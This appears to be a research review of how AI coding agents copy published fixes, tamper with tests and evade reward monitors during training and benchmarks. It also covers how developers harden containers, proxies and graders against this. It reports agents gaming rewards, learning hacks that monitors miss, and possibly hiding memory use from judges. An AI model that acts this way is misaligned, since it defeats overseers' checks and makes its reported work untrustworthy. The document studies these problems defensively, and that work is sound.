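The score depends heavily on how flagged attempts are counted. *One to More, More to One* (2026), which describes a training method for software engineering agents, also gives a confirmed retrieval a score of zero and keeps it in the total. Under that rule, the unmonitored Qwen-Turbo scores 40.22%, compared with 64.6% if its flagged attempts are left out. Testing both versions in containers without network access or future commits would have shown how well each could repair code, but the Qwen team reports no such test.

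It is also not entirely clear that the monitor alone produced the change. The introduction to *The Verification Horizon* attributes the result to both the monitor and a tool that removes training tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, but the section on the experiment compares only training with and without the monitor. The two descriptions are compatible if both training runs used the filtered tasks.

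### The late collapse

The team also tracked both models during training. In the unmonitored run, the ordinary pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes came from shortcuts. Clean passes fell sharply late in that run, which did not happen in the monitored run.

The timing fits the small model, in which copying spreads slowly at first and then quickly. Clean passes make up (1 − *a*)*h* of all rollouts, where *a* is the share that copy and *h* is the pass rate among those that don't. If *h* stays at 60% while copying rises from 10% to 60% of rollouts, clean passes fall from 54% to 24%. The collapse is good evidence that the agent came to rely on shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the agent got worse at repairing code.

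It also means the 20-point gain depends on when the team stopped training, because an earlier checkpoint of the unmonitored run would have come closer to the monitored one.

### The same monitor in training and testing

The same monitor corrected the reward during training and identified clean passes in the test. If the agent copied a fix in a way that none of the monitor's patterns covered, it earned the full reward in training, and the attempt counted as a clean pass in the test. The 0.56% rate of hacked passes therefore includes only copying that the monitor could detect, which is the kind that training had discouraged.

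The fall in total passes is somewhat reassuring. If the model had merely switched to routes that the monitor missed, its total would probably have stayed near 68.79%. Instead the total fell by almost 8 points, as expected if the model had stopped copying at least some answers it could not work out itself. The fall does not measure how much undetected copying remains among the 60.53%.

A second automated judge would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a small model penalised by a monitor often learned to hack in ways that evaded both this monitor and others it had never trained against.

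In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on contest problems where the agent could edit the visible tests or hard-code the expected outputs. Their monitor reads the model's internal states while it writes code, and the training program subtracts a penalty based on the monitor's score. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. Each problem also had 12 hidden test cases, which provide an independent check on verifier tampering because deleting a visible test does not make the code pass them. Hidden tests can't provide the same check on solution retrieval, because a copied reference fix passes them.

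People could instead read a random sample of the clean passes. If they read 100 and found no copying, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of clean passes were copied. Copying would then account for less than two points of the monitored Qwen-Turbo's score. The Qwen team does not report such a sample.

### How much copying a monitor has to catch

The small model also gives a rough standard for how good a monitor must be. As before, *c* is the pass rate when copying. Suppose the monitor catches a share *d* of copied rollouts and gives them a reward of zero. The expected reward for copying falls from *c* to (1 − *d*)*c*, and copying becomes less common only if this is lower than the reward for honest work:

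(1 − *d*)*c* < *h*, which means *d* > 1 − *h*/*c*

If copying passes 90% of the time and honest work passes 30%, the monitor has to catch more than two thirds of the copying for honest work to earn more reward on average. If honest work passes only 5% of the time, the monitor has to catch more than 94%. On tasks that the agent never solves honestly, copying earns more than honest work if the monitor misses even one copy.

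Removing such tasks therefore makes monitoring easier. The Qwen team's filter removes some of them. The team found that tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be low-quality than tasks it usually solved.

Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty directly, though the hack was verifier tampering rather than copying a fix. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could replace the function that ran the tests. Without monitoring, the model learned the hack in every run on the hard set, where it initially solved 20% of the problems, and in 60% of runs on an easier set, where it initially solved 49%. The lower threshold for easy tasks would predict a difference in this direction.

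Wong and colleagues also calculate the expected rewards under a monitor that is right 90% of the time. A correct solution earns 3 points and code that compiles earns 0.5, so a hack earns 3.5 points before any penalty. A 3-point penalty on nine hacks in ten lowers the average to 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time averages 1.55 points, and mistakenly penalizing one in ten lowers that to 1.25, which is still more than hacking earns. If the monitor were right only 70% of the time, the same calculation would give 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honest work.

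Treating *d* as fixed is a serious simplification. Suppose a monitor detects every patch that an agent downloads from GitHub but misses every use of `pip download`. If 95% of copying initially goes through GitHub, *d* starts at 95%, which looks sufficient even for tasks that the agent solves honestly 5% of the time. But an agent that uses `pip` still gets the full reward for copying, so training makes that route more common and *d* falls.

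Experiments by Wong and colleagues support this concern. The researchers simulated imperfect monitors by randomly flipping some correct labels, so the errors had no pattern for a model to learn. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate before training. A monitor's average accuracy on old trajectories therefore poorly predicts its performance in training. It matters more whether its mistakes are concentrated in one kind of copying.

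### False alarms

A monitor can also flag honest work. If it gives a share *f* of honest rollouts a reward of zero, the average reward for honest work falls to (1 − *f*)*h*, and the threshold for *d* rises to 1 − (1 − *f*)*h*/*c*. If honest work passes 30% of the time and copying passes 90% of the time, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the threshold from 67% to 70%.

Simple patterns can produce many more false alarms than that. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined a small coding agent from Microsoft Research on SWE-bench Verified. Their pattern rules flagged 21.3% of trajectories, for example because the agent had inspected commits or edited test files. A panel of three language models reviewed the flagged cases and confirmed attempted reward hacking in 2.5% of all trajectories, about one flag in eight. Most confirmed cases involved weakening a test rather than searching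 for the published fix.

Git commands caused many of the false alarms. Kim and colleagues found that the history signal came mostly from agents reading old commits to see when a bug had appeared. The panel's instructions explain how to tell past commits from future ones. The best evidence is whether a commit's date is earlier than the base commit's. Appearing in a plain `git log` also shows that a commit is from the past. Issue numbers are less reliable, because Django's commit messages cite numbers from the project's own bug tracker, while its SWE-bench tasks use GitHub pull request numbers. To confirm that an agent copied the fix, the panel needs evidence that the agent read hidden content and that its patch reflects that content.

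This more careful procedure still leaves some uncertainty. Kim and colleagues report that their safeguards made every attempted hack ineffective, but their appendix describes a Django trajectory from the last stage of training as a confirmed effective hack.

The Qwen team's monitor responds only to high-risk patterns, so FrogNano's ratio of false alarms may not apply to it. But the Qwen team counts even a plain `git log` as a possible sign of history mining. If the monitor flagged passes that didn't rely on a copied fix, the unmonitored model's clean score would be too low and the improvement would look larger than it was. During training, such flags would also teach the agent to avoid reading a project's history.

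Relying entirely on a language model is not necessarily better. *BenchShield* (2026), a system for checking whether agents earned their test results honestly, includes a trial in which a model judged a small sample of trajectories from 26 tasks. The model missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. With those error rates, zeroing the reward for flagged rollouts would increase the advantage of copying. If copying passes 90% of the time and honest work passes 30%, copying earns three times as much reward on average before the judge's corrections and would earn more than five times as much after them.

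This is probably too pessimistic for solution retrieval. *BenchShield* covers reward hacks in general, and the judge could not see other evidence, such as how the grader worked. A command that downloads a merged patch is much easier to recognise from the trajectory alone.

### A reward of zero or a penalty

Once a monitor finds that an agent passed by copying the fix, the developer has to decide what reward to give. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* cancels the reward for confirmed copies, while the Qwen team and Jiang and colleagues use penalties. Wong and colleagues also tested dropping flagged rollouts from training.

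The table shows the difference for a group with one honest pass, three copied passes and four honest failures. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and the penalty sets the reward for a copied pass to −1. For the last row, the training program removes the copied rollouts and calculates the advantages from the remaining five.

| Treatment of copied passes | Advantage of the honest pass | Advantage of each copied pass | Advantage of each honest failure |
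|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Zero | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty | +1.89 | −1.13 | +0.38 |
| Removed | +2.00 | None | −0.50 |

If copied passes receive a reward of zero, training reinforces only the honest pass. It discourages copying, but no more than it discourages honest attempts that fail. The penalty discourages copying much more strongly. It also gives the honest failures a small positive advantage, because they scored higher than the copied passes.

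The choice between zeroing and penalizing copies matters most when no honest attempt succeeds. In a group with two copied passes and six honest failures, zeroing the copies gives all eight rollouts the same reward, so the task has no effect on the model. The penalty gives each copy an advantage of −1.73 and each honest failure +0.58, the reverse of what happens without a monitor. Catching only some of the copies increases the advantage of the rest. If the program zeroes one copy but misses the other, the missed copy gets +2.65, compared with +1.73 without a monitor.

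A penalty also lowers the share of copying that the monitor must catch. If each caught copy receives a reward of −1 instead of 0, the threshold becomes (*c* − *h*)/(*c* + 1). When copying passes 90% of the time, the threshold is 32% if honest work passes 30% of the time and 45% if it passes 5%. With a reward of 0, the thresholds are 67% and 94%.

Jiang and colleagues argue that developers should also penalise failed attempts to cheat, since training should discourage the attempt itself. Setting the reward to zero would not penalise these attempts, because they already earn zero. They also found that monitors trained to recognise only successful cheating were poor at recognising attempts. In solution retrieval, though, a failed search often leaves little evidence of intent. An agent that lists the project's commits and finds nothing useful may have been looking for the fix or for the origin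 of the bug.

False alarms do more damage with a penalty than with a zero reward. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags the honest pass in the group with three copied passes and four honest failures. Zeroing all four passes gives every rollout the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from the task. With the penalty, the honest pass gets −1.00 and each honest failure gets +1.00, so training makes the agent more likely to fail.

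Wong and colleagues found that penalties worth half as much as a correct answer did not reduce hacking. In a setting where the penalty rose with the monitor's score and carried twice the weight of a correct answer, 40% of runs ended with almost all of the model's answers wrong. Dropping flagged rollouts avoids extreme rewards, but it worked no better than a penalty when language models were the judges.

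## Autumn 2026: removing the answer from training environments

A monitor has much less to catch if the training container holds no copy of the fix. In autumn 2026, Xiaomi and a smaller company, General Reasoning, published detailed accounts of how they cleaned their containers and what agents still found in them. Both were trying to build a *hardened environment*, a task container from which future commits, leftover copies of the fix and network access have been removed as far as possible.

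Gui tested frontier models in an environment of this kind, and nearly all of them still looked for the answer. They searched the project's history, then Git's stored objects, and then the whole disk for newer source code or hidden tests. A builder therefore has to clean all three places.

### Cleaning the repository

The builder first puts the project at the base commit and keeps the history up to that point. Cursor's strict harness removed that history too, leaving the agent a single commit. This is simpler and safer, but the agent can no longer find out when a bug appeared, which was the main reason Microsoft's FrogNano agent read old commits.

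The builder then deletes the remote, the later branches and tags, and the reflog. It runs garbage collection last because Git keeps any commit still reachable from one of these.

Older tags often have to stay because many Python projects, including pytest, use setuptools-scm to work out their version number at installation from the most recent tag in the history. Without any tags, it falls back to a very low number, and a program that requires at least version 2.0 of the project may refuse to run. Tags on the base commit or its ancestors are safe to keep, and `git tag --merged` lists them. Selecting tags by date is less reliable, since a branch that split off before the base commit can hold an earlier, unmerged attempt at the same fix.

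General Reasoning avoids much of this deletion by rebuilding each repository so that no commit, reference or reflog entry leads past the base commit. It describes the method in an appendix to *Avalon-M1*, a report on training groups of cooperating agents.

Checking the result is fairly easy, because the builder knows the hash of the reference fix. If `git cat-file -e` followed by that hash succeeds, the commit is still in the repository. This check misses copies under a different hash, which maintainers create when they apply the same patch to an older release. The builder can look for those copies by searching the remaining history for a distinctive line of the fix.

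Keeping the earlier history is safe only if the correct code is newer than the bug. In SWE-smith, the correct code came first, and a program then damaged it. General Reasoning found that its SWE-smith environment left the damage uncommitted, so `git diff` showed the bug and `git checkout --` undid it. Committing the damage would stop those two commands from revealing or undoing it, but the parent commit would still contain the correct code. For such tasks, the builder has to remove or rewrite the earlier history too.

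### Build products and installed copies

The builder can also leave the fix on disk while checking the task. The check runs the tests with the reference fix applied, and Python saves a compiled copy of the fixed `dates.py` when the tests import it. Restoring the source to the base commit does not normally delete that compiled file, and an agent can decompile it.

*MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi's team removes build logs, test output, leftover patches, and any binaries or compiled files that could expose the solution. The team also clears caches outside the project folder but keeps third-party packages, because the agent needs them to rebuild the project offline.

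A builder could avoid most of this residue by checking the task in one container and building the agent's container separately, without ever applying the fix there. This roughly doubles the building work and doesn't help with newer copies of the project installed as ordinary software, such as the copy of jq that led an agent to conclude its bug was already fixed.

Deleting the installed copy is not always possible. On a pytest task, for example, pytest is both the project under repair and the program that runs the tests. The builder has to install pytest from the base commit so that the agent works with the faulty version throughout.

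### The network and the grader

After cleaning the disk, the builder restricts the network, because agents that can't find the fix locally try to download it. Alibaba's Qwen team had found this with Qwen3-Coder-Next. Xiaomi isolates the whole container to keep agents away from published fixes and other versions of the package.

The last step is to grade in a fresh container. The harness applies only the agent's patch to an untouched copy of the base commit and runs the hidden tests there. The tests are never in the agent's container, and changes the agent made to its own tools cannot affect the result. The grading container can keep a network connection or the full Git history if the tests need them.

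Testing the patch in a fresh container protects against verifier tampering and against agents reading the hidden tests, but a copied fix still passes. It can also fail an honest agent whose repair depends on a package it installed, because the patch doesn't carry over the package unless the agent also recorded the dependency in the project's files.

General Reasoning has to protect a container in which the agent has administrator rights and can rewrite almost any file. It found several environments that left hidden tests where the agent could read them. The environment now adds the tests only when the agent submits, puts them in a randomly named folder, and deletes them afterwards.

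A server outside the container also compares the test tools and other protected files with a list made at the start. The list includes each file's *change time*, which the operating system updates whenever the file changes. An administrator can reset a file's modification time, but faking the change time requires control of the system clock, which the agent does not have in these containers.

### How Xiaomi defended its training run

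Xiaomi released the MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026, as reported in TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). In early experiments with the model, the company's team had seen agents obtain published fixes, and it sorted the cases into five patterns:

- installing a newer release and reading its source
- downloading a single repaired file or patch
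- cloning the current version of the project
- reading the issue discussion, the pull request or a linked commit
- checking which newer releases exist, as a first step towards getting one

In the cloning example, the agent had to fix a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. When two plots shared an axis, clearing one of them with `ax.clear()` brought back tick marks and labels that the user had hidden. The agent wrote that it would "directly fetch and inspect the relevant files from the latest matplotlib". It then cloned the current version of the project from the internet and read `axis.py`, the file that handles axes.

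All of Xiaomi's examples required a network connection, so a clean repository would not have prevented them. Checking for newer releases does not by itself retrieve a solution, because a list of version numbers contains no code. In Xiaomi's example, though, the agent checked after writing that a later version had probably fixed the bug.

Xiaomi applied its first defence before reinforcement learning, during *mid-training*, which follows general training on text and other data and prepares the model for agent work. The team took cases in which MiMo had tried to find the answer and had the model reconsider its faulty reasoning, rewrite that turn and continue the task properly. The rewritten reasoning still shows the mistake and makes the correction explicit. In the Matplotlib case, a rewritten turn might show the agent considering cloning the newer version, deciding that its job is to repair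 the code it was given, and opening the local `axis.py`.

The team found that these examples improved the model's behaviour but gave no figures. In the small model from the discussion of reinforcement learning, the examples would lower the share of rollouts that copy at the start of training. Reducing that share from 5% to 0.5% makes copying spread about ten times more slowly at first, but does not stop it.

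### An agent that looks for leaks

After cleaning the containers, Xiaomi's team ran a *hack agent* in them to look for remaining ways to get the answer or exploit the grader. The team gave it examples from the early experiments, such as recovering solutions from caches or from installed copies of the project, and it also looked for new methods. It found many that the cleaning had missed and the team had never seen in training. The team blocked these and ran the agent again, which exposed more, and repeated the process until the agent could not find a working exploit in any environment.

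Repeating the search is useful because one round can miss a leak that the next one finds. If 1,000 containers leak and each round finds 80% of the remaining leaks, fewer than two containers would still leak after four rounds. But if the hack agent doesn't recognise a certain kind of leak, that leak will remain after every round, and the final search will still report no leaks.

The model in training searches for leaks much harder. Each step of Xiaomi's final run used 1,568 tasks with 16 rollouts each, about 25,000 in total, and any rollout that found an overlooked leak could earn reward for using it. General Reasoning's *Avalon-M1* gives as its first lesson that the model in training is the most thorough auditor, because rollouts exposed many kinds of problem before anyone found them by reading the environments' code.

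Xiaomi therefore kept checking during training. For most coding tasks, if some rollouts passed and others failed, a second model examined them all together, along with their patches and test results. If the evidence confirmed that a rollout depended on a leaked or external answer, the training program set its reward to zero and recalculated the group's advantages.

The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout training for both MiMo-V2.6 models. With 25,000 rollouts per step, a 1% share would be 250 hacks per step. Unless the true share was zero, some route to an answer or some other exploit was still open after the hack agent's last clean round.

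The figure also leaves out copying that the checks did not confirm. For example, if the grader's output was unusable, the training program used the original advantages, so a copied pass kept its full credit. Some tasks with high pass rates used a different grading method. Xiaomi does not describe cancelling rewards for those tasks, although its regular reviews of trajectories may have covered them.

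Xiaomi's results do not show which defence did the most to prevent copying. The company compared one run with the grader and one without, but it measured pass rates, length and code quality, not how often agents copied. The low rate of confirmed hacks could be due mostly to the cleaning, the corrective examples or the cancelled rewards.

### Solutions in the tasks Xiaomi released

Xiaomi also published a set of training environments for other developers. General Reasoning used the coding tasks from this set, along with many other environments, to train its own model. In 519 of the 2,698 tasks (about 19%), the solution was still on the project's main branch inside the container, so an agent could print the repaired file with a single `git show` command.

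This result is surprising because the MiMo-V2.6 report describes removing later commits and their references from every task. Still, Xiaomi may not have trained its own large models on leaking tasks. The company describes the public set as a curated selection and may have packaged it separately, in which case the branch could have remained in the release but not in the training run.

Another possibility is the way Xiaomi made some of its tasks. Besides using pull requests, it had agents choose an existing function in a project and write a task around it. If the released tasks include some of these, the finished code would be older than the task, as in SWE-smith, and a clean-up that removes only later commits could leave it in place. General Reasoning does not say how many of the 519 tasks came from each source.

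The model-testing company Vals AI gave a much higher figure in the title of a 2026 post, *Two-Thirds of MiMo v2.6's Coding Tasks Leak the Answer*. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because General Reasoning counted only tasks with the solution on the main branch, and a task can leak in other ways. General Reasoning also counted tasks where an answer was available, not the share of rollouts in which an agent used one.

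### Leaks in other public training sets

General Reasoning trained on 147 environments, 48 of them in software and IT. The table shows what it found in five public sets of coding tasks.

| Training set | How an agent could get help it should not have | Does removing later commits and their references stop this? |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | The bug was an uncommitted change that Git could show or undo | No |
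| SWE-Gym | The full history contained the reference fix | Yes |
| OpenSWE | The full history contained the reference fix, and agents could also download it | Only for the local copy |
| MiMo coding tasks | In 519 tasks, the main branch contained the solution | Yes, if the solution is in a later commit |
| SWE-rebench V2 | Feedback listed the hidden tests, and agents could download the fix | No |

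In SWE-rebench V2, the environment returned the name of each hidden test and whether it had passed after every failed submission. For the date library, the agent could learn which case it had missed from a name like `test_29_february_in_leap_year`. Someone fixing the original bug would not have had this help, though it isn't solution retrieval because the agent would still have to write the repair.

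Leaks through feedback were more common than leaks through Git. General Reasoning found that 60 of its environments, across all subjects, leaked some of the answer material to the model through feedback, error messages or other data returned with a tool's output. It changed these environments to report only correctness, scores and counts. It also fixed 14 environments in which agents could recover a solution from places such as the disk, the Git history or the internet.

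Agents in OpenSWE still retrieved solutions after the Git history was cleaned. In one later audit, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or the pull request's patch from GitHub. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. The 24 sessions therefore accounted for about 87% of all the reward in the audit, so training mostly reinforced sessions that had fetched the answer.

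The gap of 0.53 is larger than the 0.30 that Snowflake's Arctic-SWE team estimated for Git commands that reached past the base commit. Each figure compares different rollouts, so differences in the tasks could account for part of it. But Gui found that attempts to recover the answer were concentrated on the hardest problems. If that was also true in OpenSWE, the sessions that downloaded the fix would have done worse than average without it, and 0.53 underestimates how much the downloads helped.

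In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 rewards of 1.0 came from network fetches. The numbers are small, but a developer who looked only at the best results would have seen mostly copied work.

### Rules for individual addresses

General Reasoning disabled the network where it could. Some environments had to install packages or download trained models, so for these it built a *proxy*, a server that all the container's traffic passes through. For each container, the proxy has an ordered list of rules that allow or deny requests by host, path (the part of the address after the host) and request type. The last rule denies all other requests.

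Rules about paths let a builder open a package registry without also opening the later releases that contain the fix. A list for the date library could work as follows:

1. Deny every PyPI address that belongs to the date library.
2. Allow other downloads from PyPI.
3. Deny everything else.

The agent can then install any package except the one that contains the fix. The rule that blocks this package has to come before the rule that allows access to PyPI. The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic, because otherwise it can normally identify the host the agent contacts but not the package it requests.

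Listing all of a project's addresses can be difficult. The public Go package server can deliver any commit of a project, even an unreleased one, under an automatically generated version number. Copies of the project under other owners' names carry the same release tags. General Reasoning therefore blocks every path belonging to the task's project and its copies before it allows Go downloads.

Within an allowed registry, this is again a blocklist, so the builder has to know every copy. The company's ready-made rules also cover Ubuntu's package servers, and a Linux distribution can carry its own package of a Python library, including its source code. A registry mirror that served only packages published before the base commit would close these routes without a list of names, but an agent could no longer install anything newer.

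The rules can change while the container is running. Setup uses broader permissions, and the environment switches to the agent's rules before the agent's first command. The proxy also closes every connection opened under the old rules, so that a download that began during setup can't continue.

When the proxy refuses a request, it immediately returns an error that gives the reason, so the agent does not wait for a response. The team can also run a list in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. This lets them find and correct rules that block legitimate work before those rules affect training.

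The proxy runs outside the container, so even an agent with administrator rights cannot change the proxy's rules, whereas it could edit the hosts file that the Center for AI Safety used to block GitHub.

### Auditing, false alarms and broken tasks

General Reasoning audited its training every one to three days, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. A program searched for Git commands that reached past the base commit, downloads from code-hosting sites, and attempts to read the grader's files. The team also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment and checked what that work did. It confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything. It made 305 fixes across 114 environments, many of them for crashes and faulty grading rather than leaks.

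Checking the highest-reward sessions is an efficient way to find copying on hard tasks, where few honest attempts pass. It works less well on easy tasks, where many honest attempts earn the same reward as a copied fix. The search for suspicious commands has to catch those cases.

Cleaning can also damage a task. If the builder deletes a tag or a cache that the installation needs, the project may no longer build, and a correct repair then gets a reward of zero. Builders can catch this by repeating the task's original before-and-after test once they finish cleaning. They should run it in a separate container, because the test can leave the fix in the container where it runs.

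Xiaomi requires the same test results in eight repeated runs, which also removes tasks with unreliable tests. The check will catch very unreliable tests, but a test that fails at random 5% of the time still has about a 66% chance of passing all eight runs.

Recording technical failures separately from wrong answers also helps limit the damage. In *One to More, More to One*, Alibaba's team records failed container builds, timeouts and invalid patches as separate outcomes in its audits. It excluded 113 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro from its own analysis because other users had publicly reported broken containers or unreliable grading. It also used task audits and controls against hacking during its training runs so that the reward would reflect whether the agent had repaired the code.

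Cleaning an environment does not remove answers that the model remembers from its earlier training. General Reasoning saw a possible sign of such memory in an environment where agents bet on past cricket matches. The agents won 61.8% of their bets, compared with the 57.5% implied by well-calibrated market odds, so the model may have already learned some of the results. In an environment that simulates insurance against natural disasters, the team altered the historical storms so that the model could not recognise the season. This is harder to do with coding tasks, because changing the code enough to disguise a known bug may also break the tests that define the task.

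## Autumn 2026: whether instructions stop the copying, and whether it is a learned habit

Xiaomi and General Reasoning tried to leave agents nothing to copy. A simpler measure is to tell the agent not to look for the published fix. The chip maker NVIDIA and the security company Dreadnode each tested such instructions in 2026 and found that they prevented most but not all of the copying. The results depend partly on what each company counted as copying, because researchers disagree about when looking something up is cheating.

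### Sound engineering or a broken test

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) contains the clearest case for leniency. The researchers had agents repair known security bugs, including one in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report described the fault as a regression of an older one, issue 56. For this run, they left the project's full Git history in the container. The agent searched the log for issue 56, found a commit with the change it needed, and reproduced it almost line for line.

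Le and colleagues call this a leak, but they blame whoever built the container rather than the agent. They describe the search as "not malicious" and write that "a developer asked to do the same task would do exactly the same thing". The commit seems to be the original repair of issue 56, which would make it older than the base commit. If so, the agent found a precedent and never saw the reference fix.

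The same researchers describe a run on a Go compression package in which the agent did get the reference fix. It used web tools, which Claude Code turns on by default, to download the patch from the project that had published it. Nobody had forbidden this, and the agent named the source in its final message. An employer would probably be satisfied with that work.

The opposing view is that the purpose of the task rules out copying even if the prompt does not. Similarly, the definition of cheating used by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes actions "out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules", as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *frontier model evaluations show they cheat* (2026). The maintainers have already merged a patch, so the only reason to set such a task is to test whether the agent can write the fix itself, or to train it to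 do so.

The weakness of this argument is that the agent, unlike the builder, may not know that the task is a test. The default prompt in NVIDIA's study is a request for changes that resolve an issue, as a real user might write, and it neither permits nor forbids looking up the solution.

When AISI asked models afterwards about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. In some of the other cases, the model may have sincerely believed that searching the web was allowed. But AISI's cases also include attacks on computers outside the test, which are much harder to defend, so the figure is weak evidence of how models judge copying a fix.

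In training, the dispute matters less for rewards than for penalties. Rewarding a copied fix reinforces the search even if the search was innocent. But if the prompt allowed the lookup, penalizing it teaches the agent to avoid something that real users may want it to do.

### Old commits, `git log --all` and memory

The studies draw the line in different places, so the same trajectory can count as honest in one and as cheating in another.

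| Study | Reading a commit from before the base commit | Running `git log --all` | Submitting a fix recalled from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gui | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| *Shortcutting the Fix* (NVIDIA) | Honest | Cheating | Cheating |
| Kim and colleagues (FrogNano) | Honest | Grounds for a closer look | Not among their categories |

All three would accept the bluemonday search if the commit was older than the bug. Kim and colleagues explicitly tell their judges that reading an old commit is ordinary debugging, even when its code resembles the reference fix. But if the agent searches the history for the number of the issue it is working on, apparently to find the fix or its tests, they count that as an attempted hack.

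Alibaba's Qwen team is stricter. In an example from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent working on a Microsoft interface library searched the Git log for pull request 8486 to find out what it was. The team lists this as history mining because the agent was looking up where a change came from instead of debugging the current code. The bluemonday agent did much the same.

Researchers disagree most about whether relying on the model's memory is cheating. Gui treats recall as honest because the model had the knowledge before the run began. *Shortcutting the Fix* counts it as cheating if the agent acts on it, for example by writing a file it says it remembers from the original project, but allows the agent to think about how the maintainers might have solved the problem.

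The stricter rule, which also covers recalled fixes, suits benchmarking, because a recalled fix inflates a score just as a downloaded one does, and neither will be available for a new bug. The looser rule suits training, because recall involves no search, so rewarding it does not teach the agent to look for answers online. The stricter rule is hard to enforce. NVIDIA's judges identify recall from the agent's written reasoning, so an agent that types a remembered fix without comment will usually go undetected.

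### NVIDIA's test of an instruction

For *Shortcutting the Fix*, the NVIDIA team tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The tasks were the 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual and the 113 newly written ones in DeepSWE. Each model attempted every task three times under each of four conditions, which combined the network being on or off with either the harness's default prompt or a longer "Principled" version. The team had removed future commits and tags from the containers.

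The Principled prompt instructs the agent to write an original solution based only on the current state of the project. Forbidden methods include downloading the project or its packages, reading commits outside the current branch, searching installed software for newer code, and recalling the original source. The prompt also states that the solution will be "DISCARDED regardless of its correctness" if the agent seeks outside help.

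Three language models judged each trajectory by majority vote. The table gives their verdicts for SWE-bench Multilingual. The last column is the share of all attempts that passed with help from a shortcut.

| Model | Prompt | Network | Passed | Tried a shortcut | Passed with a shortcut's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Default | On | 80.6% | 60.7% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Default | Off | 71.2% | 58.7% | 15.2% |
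| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Principled | On | 73.4% | 14.2% | 2.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Default | On | 87.7% | 84.7% | 63.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Default | Off | 75.1% | 83.3% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Principled | On | 75.3% | 9.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Default | On | 89.6% | 90.1% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Default | Off | 76.9% | 91.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Principled | On | 76.9% | 13.8% | 5.7% |

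Turning the network off barely changed how often the agents tried to copy the fix. This is limited evidence of persistence, because an agent discovers that the network is off only when a download fails, and the failed download already counts as an attempt. The default prompt also suggests a working connection, since it says the agent can install missing tools. Better evidence of persistence is that attempts to use local Git history and memory became more common in all three models with the network off. For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the share of attempts that drew on memory rose from 32.8% to 57.2%.

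None of the searches through local Git history succeeded, because the team had cleaned it. With the network off, nearly all the successful shortcuts came from memory. Under Gui's definition, these would not be cheating, so the success rate in those runs would be close to zero instead of 24 to 34%.

With the Principled prompt, attempts fell to between 9% and 14%, whether the network was on or off. Pass rates add to the judges' verdicts as evidence that agents obeyed. With the network on, the prompt lowered each model's pass rate to about the level it had reached under the default prompt with the network off. If the agents had kept downloading fixes in ways the judges missed, their pass rates should have stayed higher.

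With the network off, the judges found far less use of memory under the Principled prompt, yet pass rates stayed level or rose by about two points. These scores can't be used to check whether the agents obeyed the ban on memory. The agents may have solved those tasks without it, or they may have kept using it and stopped mentioning it.

### How far to trust the judges

The three judges were the models the team was testing, so each model had one vote on its own behavior. A model that treats a certain lookup as acceptable when it works as an agent may also accept it as a judge. The majority rule reduces this risk, since at least one other model has to agree, but all three could make the same mistake.

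Two members of the team therefore checked 400 of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's trajectories, covering 100 tasks under all four conditions. They agreed with the judges about attempts in 87.8% of cases, but the errors were unevenly spread. For the Principled prompt with the network on, the reviewers found attempts in 33% of trajectories and the judges in 21%. The gap was wider for successful shortcuts, with 33% according to the reviewers and 10% according to the judges.

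The judges therefore overstated how well the prompt worked. The reviewers' 33% does not estimate the rate over the whole benchmark, because the team favoured tasks on which the verdicts differed between conditions. But the reviewers also saw a large drop, since they found attempts in 91% of trajectories on the same tasks under the default prompt.

### Searching for fixes that nobody has published

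DeepSWE's tasks have no merged fix to find, so they show how often agents search for one even when the search can't succeed. Under the default prompt, the agents still tried shortcuts in 55.5 to 89.1% of attempts. With the network on, 6 to 17% of attempts involved a shortcut that the judges considered helpful, and only 3 to 8% both used one and passed.

With the network off, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had no successful shortcuts. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had them in 24% of attempts, all from memory. This is odd because the tasks have no original fix to remember. The model may have recalled related code from the same projects, or its training may have included solutions that DeepSWE later published. The judges may also have erred, as they disagreed with each other in about a quarter of those cases.

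The Principled prompt cut copying attempts on DeepSWE to between 1% and 10%. Changes in pass rate ranged from a 5.6-point drop to a 4.7-point gain. With 339 task attempts per condition, chance could produce changes of about that size, so there is no clear sign that the instruction hurt performance.

### Dreadnode's warnings

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) tested instructions on a different kind of task. They gave 22 models from seven companies a web search tool and 23 of the Cybench hacking puzzles. Each model tried every puzzle once with no warning, once with a standard instruction not to look for the answer, and once with a severe warning that listed forbidden actions, said the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure.

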